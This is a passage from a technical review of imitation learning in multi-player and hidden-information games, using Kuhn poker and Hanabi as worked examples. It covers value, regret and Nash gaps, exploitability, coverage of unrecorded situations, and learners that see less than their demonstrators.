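| Rainbow and Valuebot | 22.0 | 18.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Rainbow and Holmesbot | 22.0 | 15.8 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Holmesbot and Valuebot | 15.8 | 18.5 | 17.4 and 17.5 |

The two MAPPO programs used the same learning method and differed only in their random starting point. Each would look like an excellent imitation of the other if someone compared the scores they get when playing with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues mention a method, SPARTA, that averages 24.61 with its own copy, and warn that programs trained this way often rely on specialised conventions. The value gap in a cooperative game therefore has to be measured by pairing the learner with the demonstrator's usual partners.

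That test can also pass a poor copy. Holmesbot does better with Valuebot than with itself, so the highest-scoring partner is not necessarily the most similar one. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), four rule-based programs scored between 14.0 and 17.6 in every combination. One of them, Piers, averaged 17.6 with its own copy and 17.3 with another called IGGI. If a learner trained to copy Piers ended up playing like IGGI, Piers would hardly do worse with it. (Zand and colleagues' versions of the same two programs managed only about 13 together.)

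Training a program with copies of itself does not always produce private conventions. R3D2, the program in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), learned this way and still scored about as well with partners from other training runs as with a copy of itself. Language models may also be less sensitive to a change of partner, although the evidence is preliminary. In a small experiment in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of o4-mini that included one Grok 3 Mini scored between the two models' own averages of 14.9 and 11.3.

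### When prediction and performance disagree

The bridge clone predicted its demonstrator well but performed slightly worse than the demonstrator. In other studies, the learner that predicts better performs much worse. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a group at DeepMind recorded 610,608 short episodes in a simulated playroom. One person looked around the room and typed an instruction or question, such as a request to lift a certain toy, and a second person carried it out or answered. The group held back a tenth of the episodes from training and used them to measure how much probability each trained program gave to the second person's recorded movements.

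They trained some programs only on the records, by behaviour cloning with or without extra training objectives. Others also practised in the playroom, using adversarial imitation. The programs that had practised were worse at predicting the held-back movements. But when people watched recordings of the programs at work, they ranked them the other way round:

| Training | Judged successful |
|---|---|
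| Behaviour cloning | 20% |
| With extra objectives for linking words and images | 37% |
| With practice as well | 47% |
| With practice partly on recorded human instructions | 57% |

Judges rated humans successful more than 90% of the time. Part of the explanation is that errors can compound when a program acts for itself. The recorded players also did nothing at most time steps, so much of the score may come from easy predictions, as with easy folds in poker. The judges assessed success rather than resemblance, so their ratings do not show that the last program is the closest copy of a human.

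In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) traces a similar disagreement to one kind of failure. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. He measured the error in their predicted actions on 25 further demonstrations, then ran 930 trials on the real arm.

Within each kind of policy, lower error went with more success, but the number of demonstrations tracked success at least as closely. Across policies trained on 200 demonstrations, higher error went with more success (rank correlation +0.90). The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Some of this reversal could be an artefact, because Cowling measured error over different lengths of time for different policies.

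Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost the same error over the same length of time, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. In the trials where the arm moved, their success rates were 71% and 73%.

The policy with the lowest error failed to start in 96% of its trials. The error on held-out demonstrations could not reveal this, because the human operator always eventually moved. Predicting no movement even lowered the error slightly, since many demonstrations began with a pause. After Cowling removed these pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. The study covers one task on one arm, under dimmer light than in the demonstrations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other robots.

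## Situations the demonstrations never show

Cowling's robot policies got stuck through their own actions in a situation missing from the demonstrations. In a game, an opponent can also look for such situations and steer play towards them.

Kuhn poker with *a* = 0 shows how much unseen situations can affect a learner's results. The first player never opens with a bet, so even unlimited records determine only three of the second player's six probabilities. The table compares four learners that, as second player, match those three exactly and differ only in their replies to a bet.

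| Reply to an opening bet | Best response wins, per hand | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 19/18 | 10/9 |
| Calls half the time with any card | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Calls only with a K | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Calls with every K and one Q in three (equilibrium) | −1/18 | 0 |

Against the learner that always folds, a first player with a J or a Q should bet, which wins the one-chip ante. With a K, checking earns slightly more, because the learner then bets a third of its Js and the first player can call and win two chips. Checking a K earns 4/3 on average if the learner holds a J and 1 if it holds a Q, so a K is worth 7/6. The average over the three cards is (1 + 1 + 7/6)/3, or 19/18.

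In situations that never appear in the records, the learner in the second row splits its probability equally between the available actions. This is a common convention, used for example in *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025). A neural network would also produce a reply in these situations, based on the recorded situations it treats as similar, but the records contain nothing to check that reply against. All four learners have the same action agreement, log loss and betting statistics on the demonstrators' games, and the same average result against the recorded first player.

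### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

Only some unrecorded situations are dangerous, depending on whether the player's own earlier actions rule them out or only the other players' actions do.

The first player with *a* = 1/3 bets every K, so it never has to decide whether to call with a K after checking. A learner could copy everything else and fold the K in that spot. No opponent could profit from this or even detect it, because the learner always bets the K first and never reaches that decision. Game theorists call two such policies *realisation-equivalent*, meaning that they give every possible game the same probability against any opponents. To test for this, one multiplies the player's own action probabilities on the way to each information set and ignores differences at sets where the product is zero.

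The second player cannot prevent an opening bet, so the demonstrations lack the second player's replies to that bet only because this particular opponent never opens with one.

A learner's own mistakes can make a harmless gap harmful. If the learner that folds the K occasionally checks it at the start, it can reach the situation its demonstrator always avoided. Each K it checks costs it half a chip on average against the equilibrium second player. The circumstances of a match can also create a gap, as when SpinGPT played with deeper stacks than any in its records.

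### Value gap and regret gap

Tang and colleagues study a coordinator that recommends an action to each player, such as a navigation app suggesting routes to drivers. If every driver obeys, the value gap is enough to judge a copy of the app. With several players, the value gap is the largest shortfall any one player suffers under the copy's recommendations compared with the demonstrator's. But a driver sent on a long detour may ignore the app. The *regret* of a set of recommendations is the most any one player could gain by departing from them while everyone else obeys, and the *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the demonstrator's.

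With only one player, the two gaps are equal, because nobody else's replies affect what the player could gain. With several players, Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts. The table shows this split for Kuhn poker with *a* = 0. The learner copies the first player exactly but, when in the second seat, folds to every bet. The deviation is the best response above, which bets the J and the Q and checks the K.

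| Part of the first player's gain | Calculation | Chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation's result against the learner, minus its result against the demonstrator | 19/18 − (−1/9) | 7/6 |
| Deviation's result against the demonstrator, minus the demonstrators' normal result | −1/9 − (−1/18) | −1/18 |
| Demonstrators' normal result, minus the learners' | −1/18 − (−1/18) | 0 |
| Total | | 10/9 |

Ordinary imitation controls only the third part, the value gap. The second part is a property of the demonstrator, and it is negative here because betting a Q against the equilibrium second player is a mistake. The whole problem comes from the first part, and estimating it requires knowing how the demonstrator would have responded to bets it never faced.

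Tang and colleagues build a game in which the regret gap grows with the game's length. Two players share all rewards over *H* steps. Both the demonstrators and the learners choose action 1 at the start and then follow a path that gives no reward. If the first player switches to action 2, the pair reaches a state missing from the demonstrations. The demonstrators would both have chosen action 3 there, and neither could then gain by changing alone. The learners both choose action 1 instead, so if the first player switches again, the pair follows a path that gives a reward of 1 at each of *H* − 2 steps. In a 40-step game, the regret gap is 38, although the learners match the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly.

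A large regret gap means that players who understand the game would stop following the learned policy. Their deviation doesn't always hurt anyone, and in this game it benefits both players.

A regret gap of zero doesn't guarantee equal results. Suppose two partners earn 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the demonstrators choose A and the learners choose B, no player in either pair can gain by switching alone, but the learners earn half as much. Tang and colleagues prove that a zero regret gap guarantees a zero value gap only if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function.

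### Limits on learning from records alone

A copied policy can fail in states the demonstrations never recorded, but it can also fail by choosing different actions in states they did record. In the three-state game from Bergerault and colleagues, the learners match only how often the demonstrators visit each state. The second player could restore the demonstrators' play by changing one action, and would gain 5/3 per step. The *Nash gap*, the most that any single player can gain by changing policy, is therefore at least (5/3)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this lower bound is about 167, and the gap cannot exceed 200 in any game with rewards between −1 and 1.

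Bergerault and colleagues also prove that the Nash gap is zero if equilibrium demonstrators visit every state and the learner matches the frequency of every state-action pair. Without either condition, the gap can be proportional to the effective length of the game, 1/(1 − γ).

More records don't help if they all leave out the same states. Freihaut and colleagues proved in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that the Nash gap can stay large even with unlimited records and full knowledge of how actions change the state. This happens when the best response to the learned policy leads to states the demonstrators never visited.

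Records that cover every deviation an opponent could make without losing anything against the demonstrator are not always enough. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) show this in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* with another three-state game. The second player chooses between a safe state, where both players score zero, and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours the first player. An equilibrium opponent stays away from the second state, so the records never show how the first player mixes its choices there. An opponent who goes there anyway would lose against the demonstrator but can exploit the copy. They show that, for any method that uses only records, some game of this kind leaves a gap of at least (*H* − 1)/60. Betting a Q in Kuhn poker is the same sort of deviation, since it loses chips against the equilibrium second player but wins the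 ante from the learner that always folds.

Imitation is safer in games where every demonstrator plays a *dominant strategy*, a policy that is best whatever the other players do. No player can then do better by heading for unrecorded states. Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap in this case is at most 2*n*ε/(1 − γ)², where *n* is the number of players and ε is the largest average action error of any player over the demonstrators' states. The error at each state is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. With two players and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40,000ε. Since the gap cannot exceed 200, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

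No poker policy is best against every opponent. For example, the first player should never bet a Q against the equilibrium second player but should always bet it against one who folds. Bergerault and colleagues extend their bound to games without such a policy by adding a term for how far a player's best response can shift when the others' policies change slightly. This term can be large even when the measured error is zero. In Kuhn poker with *a* = 0, a copy of the second player with no measured error can change the first player's best opening with a J or a Q from a check to a bet.

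They also show that finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, for which no fast method is known. The result is less discouraging for two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and linear programming finds equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

### When one player can't move the others

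All these failures require one player to be able to lead the others into situations the demonstrations don't show. No player can do that in a *mean-field game*, which models a crowd so large that no individual affects it. In *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games*, Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) define a copy's exploitability as what one member of the crowd could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else uses the copied policy. If crowding affects only rewards, as when a full bar is less pleasant but no harder to reach, they find guarantees similar to those for a single learner. If crowding also affects movement, small errors can change the whole crowd's path, and the paper's bound on exploitability grows exponentially with the length of the game.

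Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, extend this to crowds hit by shared random shocks. They separate two questions that correspond roughly to the value gap and exploitability. A single learner in a crowd of demonstrators falls short of them by at most δ*H*², where δ is the action error and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the whole crowd uses the learned policy, the bound on exploitability also depends on how sensitive rewards, movement and the demonstrators' policy are to crowding. With *H* = 40 and all three sensitivities at 0.1, the first bound is 1,600δ and the second is about 90,000δ. The second is very loose, but it guarantees that exploitability reaches zero when δ does, which is not guaranteed in Kuhn poker with *a* = 0.

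### From states to information sets

The theorems for a few players assume that everyone sees the current state. The impossibility results still apply to games with hidden information, because fully observed games are a special case. The positive results must be applied more carefully, because a player's policy depends on information sets rather than positions. If the records cover all of a player's information sets and the learner matches the player's action probabilities at each, it has the same policy and therefore the same exploitability. But the records have to show the player's cards. A log of public bets could cover every betting sequence in Kuhn poker and still leave the policy undetermined. The learner that ignored its card, for example, still bet at the right overall rate.

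Hidden cards also make it harder to choose a sensible reply to an action the demonstrations never show. A second player with a Q has to judge whether a bet comes from a J or a K, but with *a* = 0 the recorded first player never bets with either card, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Computing a best response to the recorded opponent doesn't solve this problem, because the records contain no information about which cards a betting opponent would hold.

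Unlike the learners in these theorems, a poker program knows the rewards, because the rules specify who wins how many chips. It can therefore solve the game and use equilibrium replies in situations the demonstrations never show. In Kuhn poker, this correctly completes the second player's policy if the demonstrator plays an equilibrium, because that player has only one equilibrium policy. But if the demonstrator is a person who plays well only in familiar situations, the completed policy will be harder to beat than the person's own policy and no closer to it.

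### Getting the missing replies

If the demonstrator is available, the simplest remedy is to ask it for the missing replies. Kuhn poker has only three, one for each card, but the reply with a Q is random, so that question must be repeated to estimate how often the demonstrator calls. After 100 questions, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.05. If it is too low by that much, the learner's exploitability is about 0.024 chips per hand, and if it is too high, about 0.008. Halving the typical error in the estimate takes four times as many questions.

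For larger games, Tang and colleagues propose BLADES, which lets each player try every possible deviation, asks the demonstrator what to do in the resulting states, and trains on the answers. Its guarantee holds whichever states the original records cover, but the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. In Kuhn poker, a player has 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose one action at each information set. In Leduc poker, at least one player has more than 10¹⁴⁰.

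The two papers by Freihaut and colleagues replace the list of deviations with more selective searches. Their algorithms differ in how many questions they need to bring the Nash gap below ε:

| Method | Questions grow in proportion to | To halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

MAIL-BRO also needs a separate program that can compute best responses. MAIL-WARM first learns how to reach each state, then queries the demonstrator there. Its dependence on ε is optimal, but the number of queries it needs grows with the cube of the number of states. In limit hold'em, the cube of the number of information sets is over 10³⁹, even after merging equivalent suits. A solver could never answer that many queries, and a person's answer about a strange hypothetical hand may differ from what they would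 do at the table.

Without access to the demonstrator, one can only hope that the records cover everything an opponent might do. In Kuhn poker they do for any *a* strictly between 0 and 1/3, but some situations can be very rare in the records. With *a* = 0.01, the second player holds a K and faces an opening bet once in 600 hands. Against an opponent who always bets, this happens once in three hands, which is 200 times as often. Freihaut and colleagues use this sort of ratio, of how often an opponent could bring about a situation to how often the demonstrators reached it, in their bounds on behaviour cloning. In the first paper, the bound on the Nash gap is proportional to the ratio and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded games.

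Tang and colleagues give a game in which even a tiny average error can do a lot of harm. In a 40-step version, the demonstrators pass through a critical state in 2% of games, and the learner gives the wrong recommendation there 20% of the time. It therefore errs at one in 10,000 decisions over the demonstrators' games. But a deviating player can reach the critical state in every game, and gains 7.6 points more than it would against the demonstrators. Adversarial imitation lets the learner practise in the environment, but has the same worst case. Tang and colleagues' other algorithm, MALICE, weights each recorded state by how often a deviating player would reach it. Errors at the critical state then count for much more in training, but the method can't weight a state missing from the records.

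*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) relaxes the requirement for games whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. In these games, the records have to cover the features rather than each state. This would help greatly in poker if a few hundred features described every hand and betting sequence well enough, but the rules don't guarantee that such features exist.

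One can create rare situations, rather than wait for them, by choosing the demonstrator's opponents, as the learners do in RevengeBench. In Kuhn poker, an opponent who opens every hand with a bet would draw about 100 replies for each card in 300 hands. Against the equilibrium second player, this opponent would lose 1/9 of a chip per hand, or about 33 chips in total, twice what an equilibrium first player would lose. A human demonstrator might notice the pattern after a few dozen hands and start calling with every Q. The records would then contain the demonstrator's reactions to a reckless opponent, which are also part of their play but are not the missing replies.

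### Computing exploitability exactly

Measuring exploitability shows how much a policy could lose because of gaps in the demonstrations, although it doesn't fill them. It also doesn't require the demonstrator. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing only against fixed opponents can favour programs that exploit those opponents' flaws but are vulnerable themselves.

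An exact calculation records the learner's action probabilities at every information set, then works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information sets, it weights each possible position by the probability of the deal and the learner's actions that lead to it, computes the average result of each action, and keeps the best one. The opponent has to take the same action in all positions it can't tell apart. If the calculation let the opponent see the learner's card, it would give 20/18 rather than 19/18 against the learner that always folds, because an opponent playing first with a Q could then check against a J and bet against a K.

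Leduc poker has 936 information sets, and *StratFormer* (2026) uses it as a testbed because exact best responses are easy to compute. Until recently, few larger games had publicly available exact calculations. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released a program that handles these five:

| Game | Positions | Information sets |
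|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million |

In the phantom and dark games, players can't see each other's moves. In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell loses the turn. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. The program saves memory by storing each player's possible action sequences instead of the whole game tree, and it computes payoffs as needed.

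Rudolph and colleagues argue that small games are a poor substitute for large ones. In Leduc poker, a program meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn them precisely, while in large games it has to play sensibly in a vast number of situations it has never met. A policy trained to copy recorded play faces the same problem, so these five games would be good tests for it.

*NashDreamer* (2026) uses the program for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. It first queries its trained network at every information set in the game, so the result is exact apart from rounding in the network's output. This takes little compute for a small network, but a large language model that took one second per query would need about 70 days for 6 million information sets.

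A program can evaluate much larger games if their actions are public. In Liar's Dice, players see every bid and only the initial roll is hidden, so the program can go through each bidding sequence once and evaluate all the possible rolls together. Betting is also public in hold'em, and researchers can use the same idea to compute exact exploitability for the limit game. No-limit hold'em has far too many betting sequences for this.

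### When exact calculation is impossible

*Local best response* is a shortcut for poker that looks only one action ahead. It tracks which cards the learner could hold, using the learner's known probabilities. For each action, it computes how often the learner would fold and what the hand would be worth if both players then checked or called to the end. It takes the action with the highest estimated value and repeats the process at the next decision.

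Against the Kuhn learner that always folds to a bet, local best response correctly bets a J or a Q. With a K, it estimates that betting and checking each win one chip, because it ignores the possibility that the learner might bet after a check. If it breaks the tie by betting, it wins one chip per hand instead of the 19/18 that a best response wins. A best response wins at least as much on average as any real opponent, so a large average win proves that the learner is exploitable. A small win or a loss proves very little, since it may take several well-chosen actions to reach the weakness.

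A *trained adversary* can look further ahead. The evaluator freezes the learner and trains a new program by reinforcement learning to beat it. This doesn't require access to the learner's probabilities, because the adversary only needs to play against it. But the adversary's winnings, too, are only a lower bound. If they are low, the evaluator can't tell whether the learner is sound or the training failed. The adversary may also need very many games to find a weakness that depends on a rare sequence of actions.

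In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) faces this problem with Pokémon VGC, where each player controls two creatures at once and both players choose their moves in secret. A player has about 100 combined choices per turn, and each pair of choices has between 100 and 1,000 possible outcomes, so a single turn can play out in at least a million ways. Yu reports that searching for an equilibrium at each decision makes the program robust to "an informed best response". Yu also reports that strong human players adapt over a few games and beat the program from VGC-Bench, an earlier project.

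A winning adversary doesn't have to be a good player in general. *StratFormer* points out that a best response can become highly exploitable if its model of the opponent is wrong. Always opening with a bet wins one chip per hand from the Kuhn learner that folds, but it loses 1/9 of a chip per hand to the equilibrium second player. An evaluator should therefore judge an adversary only by its winnings against the frozen learner. To see how much a training procedure tends to miss, the evaluator could first run it in one of Rudolph and colleagues' five games and compare the resulting adversary's winnings with those of the exact best response.

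## When the demonstrator and the learner know different things

Asking a demonstrator for missing replies does not help if its choices depend on something the learner can't see. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) notes that standard imitation methods assume the learner's observations match the demonstrator's. This assumption can fail in games with hidden information. A planning program may see every card when it chooses its moves. A professional may remember an opponent's bluff from an hour ago, while the learner's input covers only the current hand. Bridge partners may have agreed in private what their bids mean. Without that information, even the best possible learner can't match the demonstrator exactly.

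### A demonstrator that sees the bettor's card

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds a Q and faces a bet from an opponent who is equally likely to hold a J or a K. The demonstrator can see the opponent's card, so it calls against the J and folds against the K. It wins two chips in the first case and loses one in the second, for an average gain of half a chip. The learner sees only its own Q and the bet.

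| Policy | Agreement with the demonstrator | Total variation | Log loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100% | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Calls half the time | 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| Always calls | 50% | 0.5 | infinite | 0 |
| Always folds | 50% | 0.5 | infinite | −1 |

Agreement and total variation do not distinguish the three learners. A learner that calls with probability *c* is at distance 1 − *c* from the demonstrator when the opponent holds a J and *c* when the opponent holds a K, so the average is 1/2 for every *c*. Log loss is lowest for a learner that calls half the time, but one that always calls earns half a chip more.

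The 0.69 is ln 2, and training cannot reduce it. The demonstrator never randomises once it has seen the card, so its entropy is zero and all of the log loss is KL divergence. In general, the lowest average forward KL a learner can reach is the *mutual information* between the demonstrator's action and the hidden facts, given what the learner sees. This measures how much an observer could learn about those facts from the action, which here reveals the card completely.

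If the records leave out the bettor's card, the demonstrator appears to call at random half the time, and the learner appears to copy it perfectly. The difference is visible in the results, because the demonstrator never loses a call.

The learner's policy also depends on which opponent was betting in the records, even though the demonstrator follows the same rule against each. An equilibrium opponent bets a K three times as often as a J, so the demonstrator calls a quarter of the bets, and so does the learner. The equilibrium calling rate is one in three, so an opponent who bluffs with every J can gain 1/24 of a chip per hand against the learner.

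### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the difference between a demonstrator's policy and the best imitation available to a learner that sees less the *imitation gap*. They prove that if the learner minimises log loss and can represent any policy based on what it sees, its policy for each set of positions it cannot tell apart is the mean of the demonstrator's policies over those positions. The mean is weighted by how often each position occurs in training.

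In the appendix to their paper, Weihs and colleagues also discuss how to measure the gap. The distance can differ between positions that the learner can't tell apart. For example, the learner that calls a quarter of the time is at distance 3/4 from the demonstrator when the bettor holds a J and 1/4 when the bettor holds a K. Averaging over both cards, with the K three times as likely, gives the information set a single score of 3/8. Weihs and colleagues suggest averages like this but used the distance at single positions in their experiments.

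One test task has four doors. The first opens with a fixed ten-symbol code, one of 59,049 possibilities, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. The demonstrator knows which door has the 2 and opens it. A learner that imitates it opens one of the three at random and averages −2/3. Without the demonstrator's knowledge, the best policy is to learn the code and take the 1. That policy never opens the same door as the demonstrator, while the imitator does so a third of the time, so action agreement ranks the imitator higher even though it earns less reward.

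To deal with this, Weihs and colleagues train an extra policy purely by imitation and compare it with the demonstrator. The main learner imitates the demonstrator where the two are close and learns from the reward where they differ. With ten randomly chosen training settings, the best imitation learner got an expected reward of −0.59 on the doors task, compared with 0 for the best learner trained on reward alone and 1 for the best learner using the new method. The method needs a reward, and it produces a more useful player rather than a closer copy of the demonstrator.

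Another of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end and a learner that can see only nearby squares. If the corridor runs from −10 to 10 and the learner starts in the middle and sees one square ahead, the averages work out as follows:

| Policy | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator, which knows where the goal is | 10 |
| Best policy for the learner: walk to one end, turn back if it is empty | 19 |
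| Average of the demonstrator's policies: toss a coin at each step until an end is in view | 91 |

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the demonstrator and the learner could see. Learners did almost as well as possible when the demonstrator saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw slightly further. The largest differences in viewing distance did not always give the worst results.

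### Copying a planner that sees everything

In *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2022), Boney, Ilin and colleagues deliberately trained learners on a demonstrator that could see all the hidden information in two video games. In Clash Royale, each of the two players deploys troops from a hand of cards the other can't see. In Pommerman, four players lay bombs in a maze and can't see where the power-ups are or which ones the other players have collected.

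Planners for such games usually try many guesses at the hidden facts, but the game software didn't allow this. Boney and colleagues instead had the planner search ahead from the true position, then trained a network, the follower, to predict the planner's choices from one player's view. During training, the follower played the games, and the planner supplied the move it would have made in each position.

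In Pommerman, each player faced three copies of a rule-based program for 400 games:

| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Planner | 51.3% |
| Follower trained on its own games | 23.3% |
| Follower trained on the planner's games | 17.4% |
| A fourth copy of the rule-based program | 19.2% |

The better follower won less than half as often as its demonstrator. The follower's lead over the rule-based program was about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so it may not be the stronger player of the two.

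The Clash Royale follower did better, winning 71% of its games (±9 points) against a behaviour clone trained on 76 million frames of human play, even though the follower trained on only 300 battles. Against the planner, its demonstrator, the follower won 6.6% of games and the clone won 6.1%. Win rate against the demonstrator therefore did not separate two learners that were clearly unequal when they played each other.

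Hidden information is only one reason for the followers' losses. The planner also simulates many possible continuations before each move, while a follower has to choose its move immediately. Training another follower with a full view of the game would show how much of the shortfall comes from hidden information.

The Clash Royale follower also learns to predict the planner's estimated chance of winning with each move, rather than the planner's choice of move, and plays the move with the highest prediction. This avoids the bad average in the Kuhn example. The learner would always call, because calling is worth 0 on average (+2 against a J and −2 against a K) and folding is worth −1.

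These estimates can still mislead, because they assume the player will also see the hidden cards at later decisions. For a first player who holds a Q against the equilibrium second player, a check is worth −1/3 of a chip. If the first player could see the opponent's card before deciding whether to call, the check would be worth +1/6. Boney and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over hidden states is not optimal, but report that it produced strong players.

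### Treating one's own moves as evidence

A learner with a memory can go wrong in another way. In the corridor, every recorded run that starts with a step to the right ends at a goal on the right. A learner trained on the recorded runs takes its first step at random, treats that step as a sign of where the goal is, and keeps going in the same direction. Half the time it reaches an end with no goal, which never happens in the recorded runs.

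*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion*. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is, so every box opened in the records contains the prize. A learner that models these records picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize, although the true chance is one half.

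The mistake is in how the learner updates its beliefs. When the demonstrator acts, the probability of a hidden fact *h* should change in proportion to

P(action | *h*) × P(outcome | *h*, action),

because the demonstrator knew *h* when it chose. When the learner acts without knowing *h*, its choice carries no information, so the first factor should be left out. In the language of causal inference, the learner has to treat its own actions as *interventions*.

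Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The demonstrator knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the learner begins by pulling arm 3 at random. Its belief that arm 3 is the best starts at 20% and should change like this:

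| Belief that arm 3 is best | After no payout | After a payout |
|---|---|---|
| Counting its own choice as evidence | 33% | 82% |
| Counting only the payout | 8% | 43% |

If the learner counts its own choice as evidence, it becomes more confident in arm 3 even when the arm fails to pay. In one sample run, such a learner pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and got five payouts, although arm 1 was the best. In all three sample runs where the learner counted only the payouts, it settled mainly on arm 1.

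Ortega and colleagues mention a card player who sees the opponents' hands as another demonstrator of this type. If that player bets on the flop only when ahead, a learner that bets on the flop by chance will take its own bet as a sign that it is ahead, and may bet again on the turn.

Tests on the demonstrator's games can't detect this error because it occurs only when the learner plays. In the demonstrator's games, the demonstrator chose the earlier actions, so treating them as evidence is correct and gives the lowest log loss.

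As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act, asking the demonstrator what it would have done at each point, and training on the answers. This resembles the standard way of correcting a learner that drifts into unfamiliar situations, but here more records or a larger network don't remove the need for it. Other recorded games that begin with the learner's action can't, in general, replace the demonstrator's answers, because the hidden facts in those games may be different.

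### When a learner can catch up

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar five-armed machine over 2,000 pulls, varying how often the demonstrator chose the right arm and how often the feedback was correct. Learners that counted only the feedback eventually matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information. Learners that counted their own choices matched it in some settings and failed completely in others, and a slight change of setting could make the difference between matching and failing.

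The threshold is the accuracy at which the demonstrator's choices would be exactly as informative as the feedback. Feedback that is right three times in four favours the truth by 3 to 1. So does a demonstrator that picks the right arm 3/7 of the time and each of the others 1/7 of the time. With a more accurate demonstrator, a learner that has settled on a wrong arm adds false evidence faster than the feedback can remove it. This explains why Swamy and colleagues found that clones of less accurate demonstrators recover in more settings.

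They also tested simulated running robots whose demonstrators knew a target speed that the learners had to work out. Giving behaviour cloning a memory of the last five steps made its results worse. Learners that practised while the demonstrator corrected them showed no such sharp decline, and they eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with a memory than without one.

A learner can catch up only if the hidden fact lasts long enough. If the partners who signal a card's colour with one or two fingers agree on a new code before each match, a learner who replaces the guesser can only guess in the first round. Once the card is shown, the learner knows the code for the rest of the match. Over ten rounds it would agree with the original guesser 95% of the time on average, with all of the disagreement in round one. In Kuhn poker, however, a new deal replaces the bettor's card before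 the learner can use what it has found out. Reporting the distance for each round separately would distinguish a learner that catches up from one that keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for deciding whether a learner can imitate a demonstrator who observes different things. In one example, the demonstrator is a driver who hears car horns, while the learner has only video. The algorithm needs a diagram of which variables influence which others, and it finds a suitable policy if one exists.

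*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), a later reply to Ortega and colleagues, avoids asking the demonstrator anything. It assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout each recorded game. Its theoretical method estimates from each game how the environment behaved and how the demonstrator acted. When the learner plays, it follows a weighted average of the demonstrator's policies from the recorded games. It gives more weight to games whose environment would explain the outcomes it has seen, and doesn't treat its own choices as evidence.

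They prove that this recovers the right policy from infinitely many games of infinite length, in which every action occurs infinitely often in every state. Their practical version drops those assumptions but must explore the environment to learn how hidden facts affect outcomes. It did better than ordinary cloning and inverse reinforcement learning in their tests. In poker, the method could help a learner work out what type of opponent it faces over a long match, but not which card the opponent holds in this hand.

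### Measuring beliefs beside actions

Two players can take the same action for different reasons. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds a Q and faces a bet should fold if the chance that the bettor has a J is below 1/4. Someone who thinks a J is impossible and someone who puts the chance at 20% will both fold. If the antes were two chips instead of one, the threshold would drop to 1/6, and only the second player would call. Comparing beliefs can therefore show differences that would affect play under other conditions.

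A *belief distance* is the total variation distance between a player's stated probabilities for the hidden facts and the correct ones. If an equilibrium first player bets, a second player holding a Q should assign probability 1/4 to the J and 3/4 to the K, so a stated belief of 50–50 is at distance 1/4. The correct probabilities depend on the learner's information. An all-seeing demonstrator is certain of the card, but the learner should not match that certainty because it cannot see the card.

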